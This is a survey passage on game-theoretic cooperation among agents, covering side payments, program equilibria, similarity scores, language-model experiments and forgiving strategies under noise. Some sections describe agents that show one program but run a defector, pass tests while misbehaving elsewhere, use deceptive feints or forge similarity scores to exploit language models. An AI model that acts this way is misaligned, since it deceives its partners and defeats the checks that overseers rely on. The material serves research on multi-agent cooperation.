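If the first agent to commit can set the terms, each has a reason to commit quickly. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates the danger with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other.

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

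The total payoff is highest when Driver 1 swerves and Driver 2 goes straight. But suppose Driver 1 binds itself to pay 20 points to Driver 2 if that happens. If Driver 2 goes straight, swerving would now leave Driver 1 with −19, which is worse than the −10 from crashing. Driver 1 will therefore go straight whatever Driver 2 does, and Driver 2 has to swerve to avoid a crash. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1, and Driver 2 gets 0 instead of 2. Because Driver 1 doesn't swerve, it never pays the 20 points. If Driver 2 makes the mirror-image commitment at the same time, both go straight and each loses 10.

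One remedy is to hold a vote after the agents have made their commitments and cancel every commitment if any agent objects. Driver 2 could then undo Driver 1's threat. Geffner and colleagues show that with such a vote, agents can reach the highest total payoff and divide it in any way that improves on an equilibrium of the original game. But they consider the remedy unrealistic in most settings because it assumes agents can cancel each other's binding contracts.

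Their alternative is to commit in small steps. In each round, every agent can add promises only up to a small limit. Everyone sees these promises, and the process continues only if all agree. With a limit of 1 point per round, Driver 1 would need 12 rounds to make going straight its best choice in every case, and Driver 2 could stop the process after the first round.

Players can also reach a good agreement through a series of small promises. In another of their examples, two players get 0 each if both choose action A. If both choose B, the first gets 10 and the second loses 3, and if their choices differ, each loses 2. In each of six rounds, the first player adds one point to what it promises to give the second if both choose B, which brings the payoffs for that outcome to 4 and 3. If either player departs from the schedule, they end the process and both choose A. Geffner and colleagues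 prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, this procedure can achieve nearly everything that the vote can.

The agents still need a way to share the gains, and they may hold out for different divisions. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default in advance, such as an equal split, that applies if the agents reach no explicit agreement.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* considers cases where even skilled representatives might make incompatible demands and end up at war. The two sides can agree beforehand to change their representatives' instructions so that incompatible demands lead to a less destructive conflict, without changing either side's chances of getting its way. Both sides then do at least as well as under the old instructions, and they don't have to agree first on who should give in.

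## Showing one's decision procedure: readable code and similarity scores

Contracts and mediators make promises binding but need an enforcer. Two agents can also cooperate in a single round without an enforcer if each can find out how the other will decide. The partner can then check the promise "I will cooperate if you will" before choosing its own move, instead of having to trust it. It might check the agent's apparent character, its source code, or a single number that measures how similarly the two agents decide.

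### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier made an early version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As Mintoff explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993), Gauthier compared two types of agent. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if keeping it brings the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximiser keeps it if it expects to do better by cooperating than it would if nobody cooperated. In the running game, cooperating earns an expected 2p points, where p is the probability the agent assigns to its partner cooperating, and universal defection earns 1. A constrained maximiser therefore cooperates if p is above 1/2, even though defecting on the same partner would earn it one more point.

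Whether this disposition pays depends on how well agents can recognise it in each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets exploited. In all other meetings both agents defect and earn 1. Mutual cooperation adds 1 to that, being exploited takes 1 away, and exploiting somebody adds 2. The average payoffs in the running game are therefore

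constrained maximiser: 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 2rq.

The constrained maximiser does better if rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq. Dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, p/q must be above 3 for constrained maximisers to do better than straightforward ones, as in Gauthier's own example. With p = 60% and q = 10%, constrained maximisers average 1.25 and straightforward ones 1.10. If q rises to 30%, constrained maximisers do worse, averaging 1.15 against 1.30. The required ratio falls towards 2 as constrained maximisers become more common, but it is 11 when they make up a tenth of the population. To meet the condition, an agent has to get better at telling the two types apart, because simply trusting more readily would tend to raise q along with p.

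The derivation assumes that two constrained maximisers who fail to recognise each other both defect. In practice, one may cooperate while the other defects, and *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) amends Gauthier's argument to allow for this. In the running game, these mismatches don't change the average payoff if p is the chance that each agent recognises the other, because each agent then expects 1 − p + 2p = 1 + p, as before.

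Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument works only for a single agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone is choosing a disposition, r depends on their choices. When nobody else is constrained, an agent can only lose by becoming constrained.

The main objection is to a step that MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* identifies as central. Gauthier argues that acquiring the disposition is rational because it brings the highest payoff, and infers that acting on it is rational too. But the benefit comes from the partner recognising the disposition, and by the time the agent acts, the partner has already done so or failed to. Defecting at that point earns 3 instead of 2. A disposition can therefore be worth having but irrational to act on. A partner that foresees this will not trust the agent.

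One reply is to consider the choice from the position of whoever designs the agent. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) models principals who each submit a policy to play on their behalf. If the partner's policy responds to the one submitted, a principal can earn 2 by submitting a conditional cooperator and only 1 by submitting a defector. Self-interest therefore favors the conditional cooperator, and the principal cannot change the policy later. This reply works for a short program that runs as written. It is weaker for a language model that thinks the problem through again before it moves, because the model can still decide to defect.

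### Programs that read each other

A program game makes the designer's choice explicit. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and returns a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the concept in 2004 with a program that compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 2 in the running game. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and earn at most 1.

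This solution is fragile. The agent would defect against a partner whose code differed by one variable name, even though that partner would behave in exactly the same way. For their agents to cooperate, two companies writing them separately would have to agree on every character of the code in advance.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) analyses programs that avoid this problem by proving things about each other. One of them, DupocBot, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No partner can exploit DupocBot, because its proof system proves only true statements. The partner's code can be written in any way, as long as its behaviour is provable.

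DupocBot can cooperate with a copy of itself, though this is less obvious because each program seems to need the other to go first. The proof system can establish from the code that if the statement "both copies cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. According to Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still holds with a limit on proof length, as long as k is large enough.

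A program's default move can determine whether it is exploited. CupodBot is the mirror image of DupocBot because it cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when the two play each other, and Duclaux and colleagues settled it for their proof system with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the mirrored statement. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it must be the one that defects. CupodBot cooperates because no proof of DupocBot's defection is short enough for it to find, so in the running game DupocBot earns 3 and CupodBot earns 0.

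Programs can also run each other instead of proving theorems. The obvious version never finishes, because A simulates B, which simulates A, and so on. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates what its partner would do against it and makes the same move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program in the chain copies that move. With ε = 5%, this takes 19 nested simulations on average. A partner that cooperates with probability x earns

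1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)x,

so cooperating is its best choice whenever ε is below 1/2. The program's only weakness is that it cooperates with a constant defector 5% of the time, which lowers its average payoff in such meetings from 1 to 0.95.

Players who can read each other's code can still reach many different outcomes. For example, two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that program games also have a folk theorem, so a single round can support the same range of outcomes as long repeated play, including lopsided ones. The paper proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of a partner's code.

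### When the partner can check only part of the procedure

An agent's published code is evidence of what the agent will do only if that code chooses its action. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation illustrates this with two robots that exchange source code and then each press a button. Unless someone verifies that the code controls the robot's arm, the robot may press a different button from the one the code selects. The agenda suggests that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing the information behind it, might help with this verification.

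Duclaux and colleagues generalise the problem by giving each program a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. An agent has "undetectable deviations" if it can always switch to a program that makes any move it likes without changing its partner's belief. They prove that when both agents can do this, the program game has the same pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes as the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. To support cooperation, the information an agent discloses needs to change when its behaviour does, and even a very detailed disclosure can fail to do so.

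Suppose A shows B a conditional cooperator but secretly runs a defector, and B detects the substitution with probability d. A earns 3 if undetected and 1 if caught, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − d) + d, or 3 − 2d, compared with 2 for honesty. B's check therefore deters substitution if d is at least 1/2. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). This is also the minimum continuation probability under grim trigger, where the deterrent is punishment after the move instead of detection before it.

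Testing an agent's behaviour is a common substitute for reading its code, and an agent can exploit it in the same way. If B can observe A only on a set of test questions, A can behave well on those and do as it likes elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing can deter this only if A cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test.

### Language models that write and read strategies

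Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this literature by hand. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write such programs. For the reading test, they gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library, and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes on strategies that involved chance.

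Newer models probably read code better than these did, but the task was easier than the one a prospective partner faces. The test does not distinguish tit-for-tat from a program that cooperates even with defectors, because both always cooperate with a constant cooperator. It also used ordinary strategies that nobody had written to mislead a reader.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all built on the model Kimi K2, write programs to play for them. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds, after which each agent could read the other's program and rewrite its own. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, meaning code written mainly to mislead the opponent, and they did not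 substantially outscore their opponents. All three types generally did best when paired with the agents told not to deceive.

These results provide little evidence about cooperation through readable code, because the programs played ten-round games and could also cooperate by reciprocating. They increasingly did so. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A single-round test would show whether the models can cooperate by reading code alone.

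### Cooperation from a similarity score

Agents rarely have full access to a partner's code, and a neural network can hardly take another network of its own size as input. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore asked how much agents could achieve if each saw only one number measuring how differently the two policies behave.

In their simplest example, each principal chooses a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 0.9. This adds 0.1 to every reported difference, so B cooperates 90% of the time. A cooperates only 80% of the time because its own threshold is also 0.1 lower. In the running game, A gains 0.2 by cooperating less and loses 0.2 because B also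 cooperates less. A ends up neither better nor worse off, so it has no reason to change its threshold. If mutual cooperation were worth 3 and exploitation 4, the same change would leave A 0.1 worse off.

The equilibria also depend on the kind of noise. With bell-shaped noise, the running game is in equilibrium exactly when the two agents' thresholds are equal and no higher than the noise's most likely value. The agents then cooperate at most half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5.

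Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can in principle support the same range of outcomes as full access to the code. A natural measure also makes it easier to agree on terms. If the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and meets one further technical condition, then in games like this one the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, which rules out the lopsided deals that readable code allows.

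Learning to use the similarity score is harder. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex one-round dilemma, in which each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. When the networks only took turns adapting to each other, they ended up close to mutual defection in all 26 runs. When the researchers first pretrained each network to do well against both copies of itself and random opponents, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

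### How much similarity cooperation needs

In that model, a principal that submits a less cooperative policy changes the score, and its partner responds to the change. Language-model agents are more likely to receive a score calculated earlier, which defecting now will not change. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium concept for this case.

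Suppose both agents follow the same strategy and one of them considers switching. It expects its partner to make the same switch with probability b and to keep the original strategy with probability 1 − b. The original strategy is a b-similarity equilibrium if no switch would raise the agent's expected payoff. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both agents play the same strategy. When b is 1, the agents are in effect exact copies, so the strategy must be the best one they could both follow.

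In the running game, start from mutual cooperation, which pays 2. An agent that considers defecting expects 1 if its partner switches too and 3 if it does not, for an average of b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b. Cooperation is stable if

2 ≥ 3 − 2b, or b ≥ 1/2.

Under mutual defection, each agent gets 1. An agent that considers cooperating instead expects 2 with probability b and 0 otherwise, an average of 2b, so mutual defection is an equilibrium only if b ≤ 1/2. Repetition, mediators and readable code all leave mutual defection as a second equilibrium, but high similarity removes it, at least for agents that reason this way.

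Not every agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should. The calculation above depends on evidential decision theory, which holds that it should. Causal decision theory holds that an agent should count only what its choice brings about. Since the agent cannot influence a partner that is deciding separately, it should defect, the dominant action, at any value of b. Kundu and colleagues do not try to settle the question, and offer their concept as a description of how language models behave. Even an evidential reasoner loses its reason to cooperate if it moves second, because it can already see what its partner did and its own choice gives it no new evidence. A constrained maximiser would still cooperate in that position.

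### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu and colleagues gave nine language models a single round of the running game and told them to maximise their own points. They also told each model that the other agent had the same information and that its decision-making was similar to the model's own by a given percentage, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each model ten times at each similarity score. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected practically every time.

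| Model | Behaviour as the score rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, Qwen 3.5 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Moves from full defection to full cooperation, which it reaches at a score between 60% and 80% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every score |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then falls to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Randomises throughout and cooperates slightly more at higher scores |

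Another model classified the six responsive models' written reasoning and found that they were nearly always trying to maximise their own payoff and seldom mentioned joint welfare. They did not become more generous as the score rose. Many treated the score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. At 60%, for instance, a model that expects the partner to defect otherwise gets 1.2 on average from cooperating and 1.0 from defecting. Under that assumption, the threshold for cooperating is 50%, as in the theory. Some models assumed instead that a partner that didn't make the same choice would do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. Claude Haiku assumed this in one of its samples at 80%, and cooperated because it expected 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

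GPT-5.4 mini reasoned causally. Even at a similarity score of 100%, it noted that defecting was better whatever the other agent did and concluded that both agents would defect. Claude Haiku sometimes argued the same way. At 100%, it inferred that an identical reasoner would also see that defection was dominant. This may explain why Claude Haiku's cooperation collapsed at the highest scores, where the theory predicts the most cooperation.

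The models also responded to the payoffs much as the theory predicts. Raising the value of a partner's cooperation so that R was 5 or 10 lowered the theoretical threshold to 20% or 10% respectively, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once similarity scores reached 10% to 30%. The wording of the score also affected cooperation, though it should not have. When told how "different" the agents were instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference and Claude Haiku always defected. In a three-player game with the same 50% threshold, only Gemini still cooperated at high rates.

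An agent therefore needs to know how its partner reasons as well as how similar they are. If Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini both receive a similarity score of 90%, Gemini cooperates and earns 0 while GPT-5.4 mini defects and earns 3. Such mismatches may become less common, since Kundu and colleagues cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models gave answers more favourable to evidential reasoning.

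### Meaningless and forged scores

A score is useful only if it predicts what the partner will do in this game. Kundu and colleagues gave five of the models a score and named one of ten supposed sources for it. Seven were existing benchmarks, on subjects from moral dilemmas to everyday interests, and one was the prisoner's dilemma. The last two compared sequences of die rolls or coin tosses unrelated to the agents. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to high scores even when the scores were random noise. DeepSeek and Gemma identified the scores as noise but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

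An exploiter can win the trust of such models by showing them a high similarity score, without resembling its partner or studying its partner's code. Being trusted for one round is worth 2 points to the exploiter, so it would give up as many as 2 points for a believable forgery. The score is then no more informative than a promise to cooperate that any agent could make, and it may be more dangerous, because models that would ignore the promise may trust the score.

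In the running game, let f be the share of high similarity scores that belong to constant defectors, and let b be the probability that a genuine partner makes the same choice as an evidential reasoner. Cooperation is worthwhile for the reasoner only if (1 − f)b is at least 1/2. If b is 0.9, this means that at most 44% of high scores can be forged. Forging a score is so profitable that the share would probably soon pass 44% unless somebody checked the scores.

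Similarity scores can mislead even when they are calculated honestly. Kundu and colleagues scored pairs of the same five models, either by how often the two models' answers matched or by having one model judge the other's answers and reasoning. They then had the models play the running game. The table gives the average payoffs.

| Source of the score | Payoff with scores from matching answers | Payoff with scores from a model's judgement |
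|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Personality questions | 1.71 | 1.63 |
| Problems in decision theory | 1.43 | 1.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 1.02 | 1.62 |

The better results roughly match what mediators achieved in the earlier tests by Tewolde and colleagues. But the bottom row suggests that a similarity score may mean little. The models' exam answers differed so much that scores based on them led to almost universal defection, yet when the models judged the same material themselves, they rated each other as highly similar and cooperated. Outside the exam, every pair scored at least 62% by either method, including pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, which had defected at every score. A model can therefore earn a high rating by sharing its partner's moral views and still exploit that partner.

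A score from the prisoner's dilemma itself would be more relevant, but an agent that recognised the test could cooperate there and defect later. A stronger test would be for a third party to compare the programs that will choose the moves in the real game and report only the result. Each agent could then keep its code private from the other, but both would have to trust the third party's measurement and be sure that nobody could swap the programs afterwards.

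## Responding to defection without ending cooperation

Two agents that both intend to cooperate will still sometimes seem to defect because a message arrives late, a tool fails, or one agent misreads what the other did. The other agent has to respond without knowing whether the defection was deliberate. If it does nothing, an exploiter will defect again, but retaliating for an accident may start a cycle of retaliation. Grim trigger handles these errors worst because a single mistake ends cooperation for the rest of the game.

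### How one mistake spreads

Suppose two tit-for-tat agents, A and B, are cooperating and A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies A's defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting until another mistake either restores mutual cooperation or starts a run of mutual defection.

If each move goes wrong with probability ε, the long-run result is easy to calculate. Each agent's move is a copy of its partner's last move, which was itself a copy, and so on back to the first round. Every copy has the same chance of coming out wrong, so the probability that an agent cooperates in round n is

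1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ⁿ/2.

When two agents play tit-for-tat and 1% of moves are mistakes, the probability that each cooperates is 91% in round 10, 68% in round 50 and 57% in round 100. It approaches 50% for any error rate above zero and below one half. When both agents cooperate half the time, each averages a payoff of 1.5 per round instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat loses cooperation at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and that some unconditional generosity restores it without inviting exploitation.

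Mistakes lower scores much less in short games. At δ = 0.9 and a 1% mistake rate, each tit-for-tat agent's expected total is about 19.2 points, compared with 20 without mistakes.

### How much forgiveness an agent can afford

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates. After a defection, it cooperates anyway with probability g and otherwise defects. A higher g ends cycles of retaliation sooner but gives the partner more to gain from defecting.

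Take a very long game, so that δ is close to 1, and ignore mistakes for the moment. A partner that defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains T − R. In the next round it faces retaliation with probability 1 − g, which costs it R − S. The single defection does not pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), or g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

A partner that defects all the time gets T whenever the agent forgives it and P otherwise. This is no better than cooperating if

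gT + (1 − g)P ≤ R, or g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The most forgiveness the agent can afford is therefore

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

In the running game, both terms equal 1/2. Raising T to 3.5 would lower them to 0.25 and 0.4, so the limit would be 0.25, the term for the occasional defector.

An agent can forgive less when the game is likely to end sooner, because retaliation may never come. In the running game, the limit becomes 1 − 1/(2δ), which is 0.44 at δ = 0.9 and 0 at δ = 1/2. Noise makes forgiveness more necessary, but it also lowers the limit, because how an agent treats its partner then depends less on what the partner did. With mistakes in 10% of moves and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.31.

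A little forgiveness helps a lot. The table gives long-run averages for the running game with a 1% mistake rate, except in the last column, which leaves out mistakes.

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Cooperation between two such agents | Payoff to each | Payoff to a constant defector against one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 1.92 | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 1.96 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 1.98 | 2.0 |

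If an agent forgives defections with probability 0.5, its partner does as well by defecting as by cooperating. An agent that forgives one defection in ten gets most of the benefit of forgiveness and still gives its partner a clear reason to cooperate.

It also helps if the partner cannot predict which defections the agent will forgive. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and averages 2.5 in the running game. The strategy is therefore not very resistant to exploitation in this game, although *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* describes it as resistant and as better than tit-for-tat under noise.

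An agent with many partners has to be stricter if its dealings with one affect how it treats another. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* calculates how generous a population's strategy can be while still resisting a single constant defector. The maximum generosity fell as this spillover increased and as each agent had more neighbours.

An agent that knows it slipped can make forgiveness easier by apologising. In Calvert's model, it does this by cooperating once while its partner defects. Each agent then earns 3 points over the two rounds instead of 4, and the feud ends. But this works only if they agree on who slipped. If B misread a cooperative move, A sees B's response as unprovoked and has nothing to apologise for. Apologies can also be fake. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* found, in an evolutionary model,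 that forgiveness was viable when apologies were sincere, which depended on how much payoff the apologising agent gave up.

### How people respond to unreliable evidence

*How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, found that noise made people cooperate less with a partner that played strict tit-for-tat. *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in “Noisy” Situations*, by Klapwijk and Van Lange, argues that generosity helps in such cases because it communicates trust. On this view, forgiving a defection signals willingness to cooperate.

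Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, varied how well players could tell what their partners had done. Most of the 240 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas at δ = 0.9. Players never saw each other's moves. After each round, both saw the same number, which was 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected, plus random noise. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation players achieved, excluding their first games.

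| Noise in the number | Best symmetric equilibrium | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 85% |
| Low | 95% | 77% |
| Medium | 49% | 70% |
| High | 0% | 47% |
| No number shown | 0% | 27% |

Most players' behaviour fitted a rule of cooperating if the latest number was above some cutoff. The estimated cutoff fell as the noise grew, so people became more lenient. This leniency kept cooperation going at noise levels where self-interested play could not have sustained it. But it is not a safe model for a self-interested agent, because people also achieved 42% of the possible gain in one-round games, where self-interest gives no reason to cooperate.

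Better evidence does not necessarily increase cooperation. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) had students play at δ = 0.8 with a public signal of each player's move that was wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched when the players' moves matched, so a mismatch proved that exactly one player had defected. In theory, the linked signals could support full cooperation, while the independent signals could support none.

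In the last three games, players cooperated 78% of the time with linked signals and 79% with independent ones, but they reacted differently to bad signals. After cooperating and receiving a bad signal about the partner alone, they cooperated again 33% of the time with linked signals and 79% with independent ones. Leniency makes some sense when signals are independent, because if partners cooperate 80% of the time and signals are wrong 20% of the time, half of all bad signals are false alarms.

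Linked signals removed that doubt, and an estimated 40% of players then used a form of grim trigger that punished any mismatch for the rest of the game. Players seem to have used the better detection to punish more. When errors were independent, an estimated 76% always cooperated, which an exploiter could have taken advantage of. Players had also chatted for two minutes before each game, and Bao and colleagues suggest that this may have made them more forgiving.

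### When defection takes many steps

In the running game, each move is either cooperation or defection, but in most real tasks an agent cooperates or defects through a long series of actions, none of them labelled as either. Researchers often study this with Coins, a game in which two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. A player who steps towards a coin of the other player's colour might be about to defect or might just be taking a detour. A partner can also cooperate by several equally good routes, or do harm through lack of skill.

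*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018; first circulated in 2017) adapted tit-for-tat to such games. Before meeting a partner, the paper's agent trains against itself twice. It learns a cooperative policy by maximising the two players' total reward, and a selfish one by having each player maximise its own.

1. It starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever the partner does something the cooperative policy would not have done, the agent simulates the rest of the game both ways and estimates how much the partner gained.
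2. It adds these gains to a running debit and tolerates them up to a threshold, because the estimates contain errors.
3. Once the debit passes the threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then it returns to cooperation, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the running example, a lone defection gains 1 point and each round of punishment takes away 1, so an agent with a threshold below 1 would punish for two rounds.

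The table shows average points in Coins. The last column shows what a partner gains against the agent by using the cooperative policy instead of the selfish one.

| Agent's strategy | With a copy of itself | Loss to a selfish partner, compared with playing selfishly | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Switching | 63 | 16 | 33 |
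| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Only the switching agent gave its partner a reason to cooperate. Grim trigger ended up playing almost exactly like the selfish policy because it treated any unexpected action, even a harmless one, as a defection. When Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a new selfish learner with the switching agent, the learner learned to cooperate, and both earned more than two selfish players did.

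### Judging a partner by results

The switching agent has to see its partner's actions, know its partner's rewards and simulate the game. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, relaxed these requirements with an agent that looks only at its own rewards during play. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly otherwise. The threshold lies a fraction α of the way from what the agent would earn with a cooperator to what it would earn by cooperating with a defector.

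Peysakhovich and Lerer tested their strategy in Fishery, a game where two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but those that swim to the other side mature and are worth 3. An agent cooperates by leaving young fish for its partner. Agents using the strategy kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. An agent that has defected can regain its partner's cooperation by giving that partner extra reward.

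The fraction α raises the same problem as generosity. In the running game with α = 0.1, the threshold is 1.8. A partner could defect in almost one round in ten without bringing the agent's average down to the threshold, and would earn nearly 2.1 per round. A long history of cooperation also delays the agent's response. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner could defect 12 times in a row before the agent responded.

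Luck can also mislead this agent. In a version of the video game Pong where conceding a point usually carried no penalty but occasionally carried a large one, defectors could exploit the agent in short games because the large penalties came too rarely to reveal the defection in time. The earlier design, which estimates the expected effect of each action, did not have this problem.

### Matching a partner's helpfulness

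Both designs switch between two ready-made policies, but help often comes in degrees. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained "imitators" to match how helpful a selfish learner had recently been. An imitator loses reward in proportion to the squared difference between its own recent helpfulness and the selfish learner's. In one version, the researchers defined helpfulness by hand, for example as the amount of pollution an agent cleared. In the other, a neural network learned to estimate how much each of the selfish learner's actions changed the imitator's expected future reward.

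The network version worked in Coins without any instructions about coins. Its average score was −0.35 for taking the wrong colour and almost zero for taking the right one. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game that Christoffersen and colleagues used to test contracts, one selfish learner played with four imitators. It began leading cleaning trips that the imitators joined, and the group earned far more than five selfish learners did. When Eccles and colleagues then replaced the imitators with copies of the selfish learner and continued training, cleaning and rewards quickly fell. The learner had been cooperating because the imitators responded to it.

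Eccles and colleagues report that their imitators did significantly worse in Coins than Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching agent. They attribute this to the switching agent's sharper response, which makes the consequences of defection easier to learn. Their method needs no simulator and can handle larger groups, but the learned version requires all players to have the same actions and payoffs.

### Testing whether a partner is learning to cooperate

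A partner that is still learning may act selfishly only because it has not yet learned how to cooperate. In *Towards cooperation in learning games*, Clifton and Riché therefore judge the partner's way of learning instead of its current skill. They treat the choice of learning algorithm as a game between the people who deploy the agents. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither person would gain by switching to another.

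The learning tit-for-tat design requires the two sides to agree on a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for both together. In the experiments, this was the sum of the two rewards. The agent trains one policy to maximise this sum and a second, reserved for punishment, to minimise the partner's reward. It tests the partner by comparing two explanations of the partner's behaviour.

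- The partner is learning to maximise the agreed sum and sometimes explores at random. The agent trains its own model of such a learner and looks for the amount of exploration that best fits the partner's actions.
- The partner is following some other rule. The agent fits a flexible model that predicts the partner's actions without assuming anything about its goal.

After each 20-step episode, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the partner's recent actions. It repeats the comparison on many random resamples of the record to check how much the result depends on chance. If the flexible model predicts better in more than a share q of the resamples, the agent concludes that the partner has defected. It smooths this result over recent episodes and punishes a detected defection for one episode.

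To prevent feuds, the agent announces when it is punishing, and a partner that receives the announcement neither retaliates nor counts the punishment as evidence against the agent. This relies on honest announcements, because an exploiter that falsely claimed to be punishing could defect without being tested.

A low cutoff q makes the agent less lenient, so it catches more cheats but also punishes more cooperators. Clifton and Riché measured this trade-off with an exploiter that ran the same test on itself and acted selfishly only when it expected to pass. Their payoffs were 3 lower than those in the running game, so the table adds 3 back. It shows average payoffs over 4,000 steps for an exploiter that assumed a cutoff of 0.95.

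| Cutoff q | Two agents with this cutoff | Agent against the exploiter | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 2.09 | 1.19 |
| 0.75 | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| 0.95 | 1.89 | 1.59 | 2.02 |

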